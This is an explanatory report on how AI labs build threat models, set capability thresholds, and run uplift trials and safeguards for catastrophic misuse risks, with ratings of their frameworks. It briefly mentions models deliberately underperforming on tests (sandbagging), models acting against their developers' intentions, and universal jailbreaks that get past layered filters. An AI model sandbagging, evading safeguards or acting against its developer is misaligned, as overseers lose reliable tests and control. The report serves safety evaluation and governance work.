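OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which followed on 18 December, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely harm or kill many people. It tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each had four risk levels, from low to critical. In the CBRN category, a low-risk model was about as useful as a textbook or search engine. A medium-risk model helped existing experts create a known threat, and a high-risk model helped anyone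 with basic training in a relevant field do so. At the critical level, a model could help anyone create a known threat, or carry out the whole process without people. Separate criteria covered new kinds of threat.

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards on, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below. Its tests were to include versions of the model specially trained for the dangerous task, so that testers saw the worst case OpenAI knew how to produce. OpenAI admitted that its levels were "speculative", because hardly anyone had studied these risks empirically.

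Writing rules in advance at least lets a company discover when it has broken them. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in other tests it had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed tests. The extension was probably reasonable, but Anthropic set the new deadline itself after missing the old one.

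Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, covered four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not produced one. Nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

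The three original frameworks are now of historical interest, because each company has replaced its own.

| Framework | First version | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta, December 2023 | 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 |

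Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The company now publishes safety goals, along with Risk Reports that estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. The policy also contains a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories, which OpenAI chose using explicit criteria. OpenAI's May 2026 document on how its practices fit new laws describes the framework as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The company was applying it on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Version 2 may be replaced soon, however, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way.

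Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added another kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains, according to an update to the company's announcement of version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports the new levels and a higher security standard, but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

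### From a feared outcome to a threat scenario

Labs derive capability thresholds from threat models, much as a security engineer derives controls from an attack tree. They begin by choosing an outcome to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum suggests four conditions for including a risk in a framework:

- The model adds to the danger beyond what existing tools already allow.
- The harm would be severe and large, on the order of tens of billions of dollars or many people hurt.
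- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could come suddenly or be impossible to reverse.

Many familiar problems don't meet these conditions. A biased hiring tool can harm many people, but a company can usually notice and correct the bias under its ordinary policies.

Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help cause it. They can also start with what a model does well and ask how somebody might misuse it. The forum recommends combining the two approaches.

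Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which METR quotes at length, started with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Under each outcome, Meta listed threat scenarios, which are specific paths from an actor to the harm. In one scenario, a small group of such people gains enough scientific and practical ability to succeed at complex work.

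Meta then identified the abilities a model would need to make the scenario possible, such as PhD-level proficiency in biology. It rated a model moderate, high or critical by how much the model would help bring the scenario about, given how Meta planned to release it. A model with downloadable weights is harder to control than one available only through Meta's own service. Meta promised to stop developing any model rated critical if it could not reduce the risk.

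This method keeps analysts focused on actual harm. A model that is very good at biology may be mostly beneficial, and the scenario lets them explain when it would be dangerous. But they can only rate a model against scenarios that somebody has written down, the weakness Schneier had pointed out in attack trees. Meta also counted only help that a model would "uniquely" provide. On a strict reading, a dangerous model could avoid the critical rating if a competitor's model were equally dangerous.

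Once analysts have identified an outcome, they list the actors who might pursue it. The frameworks sort them mainly by skill and resources, from a novice to a trained expert or a state weapons programme. This matters because each may need different help. A novice may need someone to explain why a procedure failed, while an expert may want help designing something new.

Analysts then map the steps each actor would have to complete. They survey specialists, study comparable past technologies, and run workshops and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined attack step by step. The finished scenario specifies the tasks, the model abilities that would help with them, and the other tools the actor would need.

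The last part of the analysis is to find the bottleneck, the step that defeats most attempts. OpenAI reasoned this way about cyberattacks in 2023. At the lowest level of its scale, it did not count help with finding individual software flaws, because it thought the harm came mostly from turning a flaw into a working attack and using it. A threat model based on this kind of judgement needs revising when attackers' circumstances change.

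### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a small group that wants to make and use a biological weapon must complete five stages. The numbers are invented, and the stages are deliberately abstract.

| Stage | Chance of success without the model | Overall chance if a model made this stage certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2% |

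If each figure is the chance of completing a stage after completing the ones before it, the overall chance is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01,

so 1% of attempts succeed. Stage 3 is the bottleneck. A model that raises it from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the overall chance to 2%. If the same model instead raised stage 1 by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.7, the overall chance would be only 1.4%. In general, raising one stage from *p* to *q* multiplies the overall chance by *q*/*p*, so a given improvement does the most damage where *p* is smallest.

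This increase is called uplift, meaning how much better a person does with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Labs can measure it for a single task in an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. The ratio *q*/*p* does not depend on the other four stages, so a lab can estimate that a model doubles the risk without knowing the risk itself. But the ratio is the same whether the risk rises from 1% to 2% or from 0.001% to 0.002%, and the first increase is much worse.

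Looking only at the bottleneck can also mislead a lab. Suppose another model improves every stage by a quarter, so that stage 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.625 and stage 3 from 0.2 to 0.25. The overall chance then rises by a factor of 1.25⁵, to about 3.05%. This model helps less with stage 3 than the first one, but it is more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) accordingly advises developers to assess several abilities together, including help with acquiring materials and troubleshooting procedures.

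A model may also change the number of attempts. If 20 groups try and each has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.2. If a model doubles each group's chance and encourages 40 more groups to try, the expected number is 60 × 0.02 = 1.2, six times as many. A trial that measures how well people perform a task cannot measure how many people would want to try.

### Where to put the threshold

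The Frontier Model Forum found that companies had mostly settled on capability thresholds as a compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds. A risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, would measure what people care about, but nobody can estimate that chance reliably. A compute threshold limits the computing power used for training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

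By May 2025 the forum's six members had adopted similar thresholds for biological weapons. Each company's threshold depended on whether a model would significantly help people with limited expertise, but the companies differed on what to compare the model with.

| Company | Who would get the help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Other public research and tools |
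| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Existing tools, including other companies' models |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | Tools and information currently available |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic technical training | Tools available in 2021 |

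The shared wording leaves a good deal to each company's judgement. The forum acknowledges that no one has defined "significant", so two companies could test the same model, get the same result and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. The forum also warns that information may not be enough for an attacker, who still needs materials and somewhere to work. Crossing the threshold should therefore lead to further assessment and perhaps more safeguards, but it does not prove that an attack has become feasible.

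The choice of baseline can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose a company acts when a model makes people at least 50% more likely to complete stage 3 than its baseline does, and each new model raises the success rate by 10% over the last. No model reaches the threshold if the company compares each one with the best already available, but the fifth does if it compares them all with the tools of 2023, because 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. By the seventh, the chance of completing stage 3 has risen from 0.2 to about 0.39. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep".

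A fixed baseline seems better for tracking the total danger, but it may lead a careful company to restrict an ability that anyone can get from a less careful competitor. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to relax some safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones, though each promised to remain more protective than that competitor. Such a clause is understandable, but it makes a company's safeguards depend partly on what its least cautious rival does.

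Even a clearly worded threshold can be hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Its later policy sets a different threshold, which is crossed when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Within weeks, Anthropic had to clarify that this did not mean doubling researchers' productivity.

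In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Five days later, Anthropic told US regulators that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Anthropic believed its newest released model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about that too.

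OpenAI had described its first risk categories as "tripwires", which suggests a clear signal at a definite moment. Anthropic's decision was closer to a forecast. Acting on a forecast is probably safer than waiting for a model to demonstrate a dangerous ability, but outsiders will find a forecast harder to check than a test result.

### Attaching safeguards

Crossing a capability threshold does not necessarily keep a model from the public. Most frameworks have a second test, which is whether the remaining risk is acceptable once the safeguards are on. In the five-stage example, suppose that filters deny the model's help to 90% of the groups. The average chance of success is then

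0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 2% = 1.1%,

which is close to the original 1%. But if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, every group can use it and the chance goes back to 2%.

Labs respond by layering their defences. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for four layers. Access controls would set different rules for different users, so that a vetted safety researcher could do things the general public could not. Classifiers trained to recognise dangerous content would check prompts and answers in real time. Slower monitoring would examine suspicious conversations more thoroughly. A response team would look for new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers to catch them.

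The miss rates of separate safeguard layers can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. If three layers each miss 10% of attempts and their failures are unrelated, an attacker gets past all three 0.1% of the time. If the same disguised wording gets past all three, the figure could be as high as 10%. A company that tests each layer separately cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

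### When the attacker steals the model

Filters and monitoring work only while people use the model through the company's own service. A thief who has copied the weights can run the model on other computers without these safeguards. Labs therefore need a separate threat model for theft, with different attackers. A novice who needs help with biology is unlikely to break into a well-guarded data centre, but a foreign intelligence service might.

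The policy research organisation RAND (2024) studied model weights because they contain the results of nearly everything a lab spends on a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who stole the weights would avoid that cost and might run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked beyond recovery.

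Some features of weights also make them easier to protect. They take up terabytes, so a company has a chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them, whereas an engineer could memorise a model's basic design. Most employees can also use a model without being able to read its weights directly.

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by the resources and skill behind an operation, and set a security level for each. A company at a given level should probably be able to stop the matching group and any weaker ones.

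| Security level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies and similar institutions |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The groups mark points on a continuum, so a real attacker may fall between two of them. To judge what each group could do, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from AI companies. It kept an attack method on its list if there was evidence that somebody had used it, if several experts described unpublished cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work. The threat model for theft has a firmer basis than the one for biological weapons, because spies and criminals have stolen computer files many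 times. But the ratings of each group's abilities are still rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

A company's choice of which attackers to defend against affects its security measures. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included requiring more than one person to authorise access to weights, granting that access only temporarily, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. Requiring more than one person to authorise access addresses the rogue administrator, a problem that Kohnfelder and Garg had left to company policy in 1999.

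In May 2025, however, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. (ASL, or AI Safety Level, is Anthropic's own scale, and its numbers do not correspond to RAND's.) The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the change minor, but an insider already has some of the access an outsider must obtain, so bribing or recruiting one may be among the cheaper ways to steal the model weights.

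Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences private, but RAND worries that the public would then depend on the judgement of one security team, whose views might be unusual. A common scale of security levels helps because a company can say which attackers it expects to stop without revealing how, and a government can ask whether that is enough for the model in question. Security levels don't help with a model whose weights the company has already published.

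### A dangerous product without a patch

Much of this would have been familiar to a security engineer in 1999. The labs still identify attackers, break their plans into steps and place controls where they will be most effective. They also hire outsiders to test their systems by attacking them.

STRIDE was designed to protect a product and its users from an intruder who makes the product do something it shouldn't. A lab must also consider a paying customer who, without breaking into anything, uses the model's abilities to harm people who may never have heard of the company. Those abilities may also help a medical researcher find a drug, so the lab can't simply remove them as it would a software bug.

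Fixing a model is also less complete than patching software. A lab that learns of a new jailbreak can retrain its classifiers to recognise it. If Anthropic could not patch the problem at once, it planned to reinforce the model's safety instructions in the meantime. Both measures leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, and a differently worded prompt may still draw it out. If someone steals the weights, the lab cannot fix the stolen copy.

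In some threat models, the AI model itself acts against its developer's intentions, with no human attacker involved. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described this kind of risk as entirely new, with no established methods of assessment. Analysts can still map the steps such a model would have to take and look for places to stop it, but its developer may already have given it access to the systems it would need to attack.

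## How threat scenarios are tested and graded, 2024 to 2026

After an AI lab writes a threat scenario, it has to test whether a model would help someone carry it out. Testers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they use substitutes, such as an exam, a written plan or laboratory work with a harmless virus. Results are more informative when the substitute closely resembles the real task.

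### From question sets to simulated attacks

The easiest way to judge a new model is to compare it with an older one, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls a relative capability assessment. Developers give both models the same benchmarks, such as sets of biology questions. If the new model scores consistently lower than one they have already judged safe to release, they infer that it is safe too. The comparison is quick because a computer can mark the answers, but it is much less useful for a model that outscores all its predecessors. A low score can also mislead developers if the model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

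A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can help with the bottleneck in a scenario. Testers often base the pass mark on what human experts can do. Anthropic ran several of these tests on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, with mixed results. Opus 4 beat the experts' average of 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images, but an earlier Anthropic model had too, so the test could no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote another test, which had 33 questions on biological weapons. Anthropic would have been concerned if the model had done at least as well as experts on 27 of them. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor. Anthropic did not put much weight on that result either, because people had marked the answers by hand and the scores were unreliable.

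A model's failure on a bottleneck test is reassuring only if the experts chose the right bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that is bad at devising new biological threats but still helps an attacker in a way nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models with complementary strengths, or use an old model with tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it.

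A threat simulation of misuse is an uplift trial that covers a long stretch of the scenario instead of a single task, so testers don't have to guess the bottleneck in advance. But a simulation is expensive, and the organisers make the task easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying a laboratory, materials and a clear goal. A simulation with too few participants may also miss a real effect. The forum suggests running these studies periodically to follow the overall danger, since a lab could hardly run one for every model. They were rare in 2025. *Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, lists a trial at only one of seven companies, Anthropic. The institute evidently did not count OpenAI's older study of GPT-4.

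For every type of test, developers try to use a version of the model without safety training, because a model that refuses to answer may still contain knowledge that a jailbreak could extract. The forum also advises them to leave a margin for better prompting techniques, which users often discover soon after a release.

Anthropic uses some tests to rule a danger out and others to rule it in. If a model does badly on an easy test of a necessary skill, the lab can rule the danger out and stop there. To show that a model has crossed a threshold, the lab needs strong performance on harder, more realistic tasks, usually with human participants. If a model does well on the easy tests but has not been through the hard ones, as happened with Opus 4, the danger is neither ruled out nor ruled in, and the lab needs rules for how to treat the model.

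### OpenAI's study with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early attempt to measure uplift in people. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All participants could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

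Each participant had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant.

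OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for greater concern. For almost every task, more of the people with GPT-4 reached that score, but again the difference was not significant.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh (2024) thought this might overstate the results. The words "at most" seem too strong, because with only about 25 people in each group the study could detect only very large effects. GPT-4 also had no web browsing or data-analysis tools, and participants worked alone. OpenAI was more careful elsewhere, acknowledging that nobody knew what size of increase would matter and that statistical significance was a poor test by itself. A lab that waits for significance before acting could release a dangerous model because its trial was too small to detect the danger.

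GPT-4 is now obsolete, so the study's numbers are mostly of historical interest. Participants also found detailed information about dangerous agents online more easily than OpenAI had expected.

### Anthropic's trial and the ASL-3 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, stricter safeguards and security measures than it had used for any earlier model. The relevant threshold was the ability to give people with a basic technical background significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An uplift trial was one of the main pieces of evidence.

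Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
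| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic's threat analysis had set the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 times, and the point of significant additional risk at 5 times. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger, even though every participant had made at least one critical error.

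That caution was reasonable given how uncertain the scores were. If each group's true average could be anywhere within the margins in the table, the uplift from Opus 4 could range from about 1.3 times (50/38) to about 6.3 times (76/12), which includes both of Anthropic's limits.

The trial could have reassured Anthropic, but even a very dangerous model could not have reached the upper limit, an uplift of 5 times. The control group scored 25%, so a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if this means a gap of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible gap was 75.

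Other evidence made Anthropic more worried. Opus 4 carried out two long virology tasks on its own, with five attempts at each, and scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. A score below 50% would have ruled out the danger, and a score above 80% counted as a sign of it. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and found that it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process but still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

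Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4 without determining that the model had crossed the threshold. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required them unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Under this rule, a small and noisy trial leads to more protection, whereas under the opposite rule it would have been a reason to do nothing.

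### The laboratory trial

A good written plan may still fail in the laboratory. Biologists rely on tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping a culture sterile or recognising unhealthy cells. Anthropic's staff were unsure how much of a barrier the need for tacit knowledge was, since some of the experts they surveyed thought its importance was overstated.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous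 requests. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The only training they received was in safety and, before random assignment, four hours on how to use language models.

The tasks modelled the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The trial used a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Participants received only a goal for each task and had to work out the method and choose the right materials themselves. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

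Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five people without them (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in that task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but one significant result among several comparisons is fairly weak evidence.

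Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 recorded steps. So AI probably helped a little, mostly by getting people started.

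The participants' experience supports a modest estimate of how much AI helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, errors that a novice could not easily spot.

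The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the labs that made the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues report that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered the main outcome in advance, which would have made it hard for anyone to change the question to get a convenient answer.

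### What a null result from mid-2025 leaves open

The trial found no significant difference in the main outcome, but it could have missed a real one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people in either group completed the core tasks that the trial lost most of its ability to detect an effect. If access to AI had doubled the odds of completing those tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If it had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

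Later models also differ from those in the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 only after six of the eight weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Assembling DNA was one of the hardest tasks, and the models often gave wrong answers about it. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools trained on biological data make far fewer such errors. Better help with a bottleneck like this could sharply raise the overall chance of success.

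Users may improve too. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing culture might have given the model more information than a description. Using the models more did not predict success at growing cells, so practice alone may not be enough, but better training or a more convenient interface might be. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

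The trial also tested only novices, and only some of the work an attack would require. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, so success would not have proved that an attack was feasible. But a trained biologist who can recognise a wrong answer may get much more from the same model than a novice. There was some sign of this in OpenAI's 2024 study, where biologists gained more than students, though the biologists also had a less restricted model.

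Trials of this size are too slow to keep up with model releases. The last session was in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, when the labs already had newer models. A trial can still show how far benchmark scores overstate practical help, and labs can use that to interpret cheaper tests. They would have to repeat the trial occasionally to check that the gap had not changed.

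### Estimating risk in numbers

An uplift figure does not measure how much risk a lab is adding to the world. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, wants labs to work out that risk and publish the limit they are willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Siméon Campos of SaferAI and others adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

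The company first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. It then chooses a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger such as the result of an uplift trial, and a key control indicator, which measures how well its safeguards work. A threat model connects the two indicators. If the risk indicator reaches a certain value, the control indicator must reach a corresponding value, or the company pauses development or release.

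As an example, suppose a company will accept at most one additional mass-casualty attack every 2,000 years, or 0.0005 a year. Let *N* be the number of groups that attempt such an attack each year, *p* each group's chance of success without the model, *u* the uplift, and *m* the share of groups that get past the safeguards. The number of attacks the model adds each year is

*N* × *p* × *m* × (*u* − 1).

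Suppose five groups try each year and one attempt in a thousand succeeds without the model. If the uplift is 1.42, the best estimate from the laboratory trial, the model would add 0.0021 attacks a year without safeguards. That is about four times the tolerance, so the safeguards must stop 76% of the groups. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the trial's range and for ten times as many attackers. Only the uplift figures are real, and they come from single laboratory tasks, so the results are purely illustrative.

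| Uplift | Share the safeguards must stop, 5 groups a year | Share the safeguards must stop, 50 groups a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | None | None |
| 1.42 | 76% | 98% |
| 2.62 | 94% | 99.4% |

The required safeguards range from none to nearly perfect, depending on the uplift and the number of attackers. A large trial could not estimate the uplift precisely, and the number of attackers is unknown. The inputs may also combine in unexpected ways. An uplift of 1.42 on each of three tasks would multiply to about 2.9, but Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimated an uplift of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks.

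The Frontier Model Forum makes this kind of objection in general terms, calling the step from even the most realistic simulation to a numerical estimate of real-world risk "fundamentally difficult" and adding that researchers have not agreed on a method. But it also lists ways researchers have begun to make such estimates, including expert surveys and formulas that combine uplift with the number of possible attackers and their chance of success.

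The forum is right that the answers are unreliable, but capability thresholds have the same problem. A company that promises to act when a model gives "significant" help has also made an unstated guess about how many attackers there are and how likely they are to succeed. Anthropic already uses a probabilistic model internally for its best estimate of how test results translate into real uplift. SaferAI's approach would let outsiders see and challenge such assumptions. But a company could pick convenient inputs and present the result as a measurement, so it would need to publish a range and explain where each input came from.

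### Scoring the frameworks and the companies

Stelling and colleagues also used SaferAI's method to grade the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, giving 0% for a practice it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary one. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than wording such as "we may consider".

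| Company | Overall score | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

Risk identification includes risk modelling, which means working out how a danger could develop into harm. Meta scored 41% on risk modelling and xAI 31%, because they were the only two companies to publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. The other ten scored between 4% and 29%. No company published probabilities or severity scores for its scenarios. None scored above 10% on searching for kinds of risk not already on its list.

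Stelling and colleagues graded the companies against a deliberately high standard, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. They accept that low scores may be natural for a young field, but immature science can't explain all of the poor results. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

The study scores what companies have promised in one kind of document, so it doesn't count unpublished threat models, however good, or check whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic got no credit for its uplift trial because it reported the trial in a system card. Anthropic's scores are also for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

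The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies do as well as what they have written. Its risk-assessment grades cover tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard the testers tried to draw those capabilities out, human uplift trials, independent review of the tests, outside testing before release, and bug bounties. In the summer 2026 edition, which uses evidence up to 3 June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

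Seven people gave the grades:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook
- Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison
- David Krueger of the University of Montreal, a former research director at the UK AI Security Institute
- Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, who studies responsible AI development
- Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative
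- Yi Zeng of Renmin University, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing
- Sneha Revanur, founder of the campaign group Encode

Each grader decided how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades without publishing them individually. The panel is well qualified, but several members are publicly associated with warnings about AI, so it is not a random sample of expert opinion. The letter grades are best read as the considered judgement of a small group.

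xAI shows how much the choice of evidence matters. It came second for risk modelling among the twelve frameworks, but the index found large gaps in its actual testing, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research. The index also found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. A written scenario is of little use if nobody tests the model against it or acts on the result.

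### The charge of unjustified confidence

A more basic criticism is that the whole approach assumes too much knowledge. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this criticism in the essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They examined frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025, all of which the companies have since revised. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years about AI more capable than people, published the essay, though its writers speak only for themselves.

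Collman and colleagues argue that test results set a lower limit on a model's ability, but that the companies' frameworks often treat them as an upper limit. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may also have it, if the testers used poor prompts or the model deliberately underperformed. To illustrate the problem, they add missing words to the companies' sentences. For example, they change Google DeepMind's reference to models that "pose risks of severe harm" to models that "we assess to pose risks of severe harm".

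They also object to working from a list of scenarios, which they compare to crossing a minefield by avoiding only the mines one can detect. Anthropic's policy promised to make a compelling case that none of the threat models it left out carried substantial risk. But it left out highly persuasive AI on the grounds that nobody yet understood it well enough, when that lack of understanding was a reason to leave a wide safety margin.

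None of the five frameworks gave any probabilities or stated how much risk would remain after safeguards. Collman and colleagues want each lab to estimate its total risk, including the risk from dangers it has not thought of, and to say how much risk it would accept. They note that NASA publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the limits that would make it stop. They suspect that labs avoid such figures because honest ones would make it hard to justify continuing.

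The labs can fairly say that they account for the limits of testing. Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 without proof that they were necessary, because it recognised that its tests could miss something. It later said that better test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out the danger. The Frontier Model Forum also advises developers to treat negative results cautiously, report margins of error and assume that results will go out of date, but this advice is not binding.

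The labs' defences are much weaker against dangers that nobody has listed, because extra caution near known thresholds does not cover a risk for which a lab has set no threshold. Collman and colleagues credited OpenAI for promising in its 2023 framework to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk, but thought the search would not protect anyone in the meantime. Stelling and colleagues later scored the twelve frameworks and found no such commitment in any of them.

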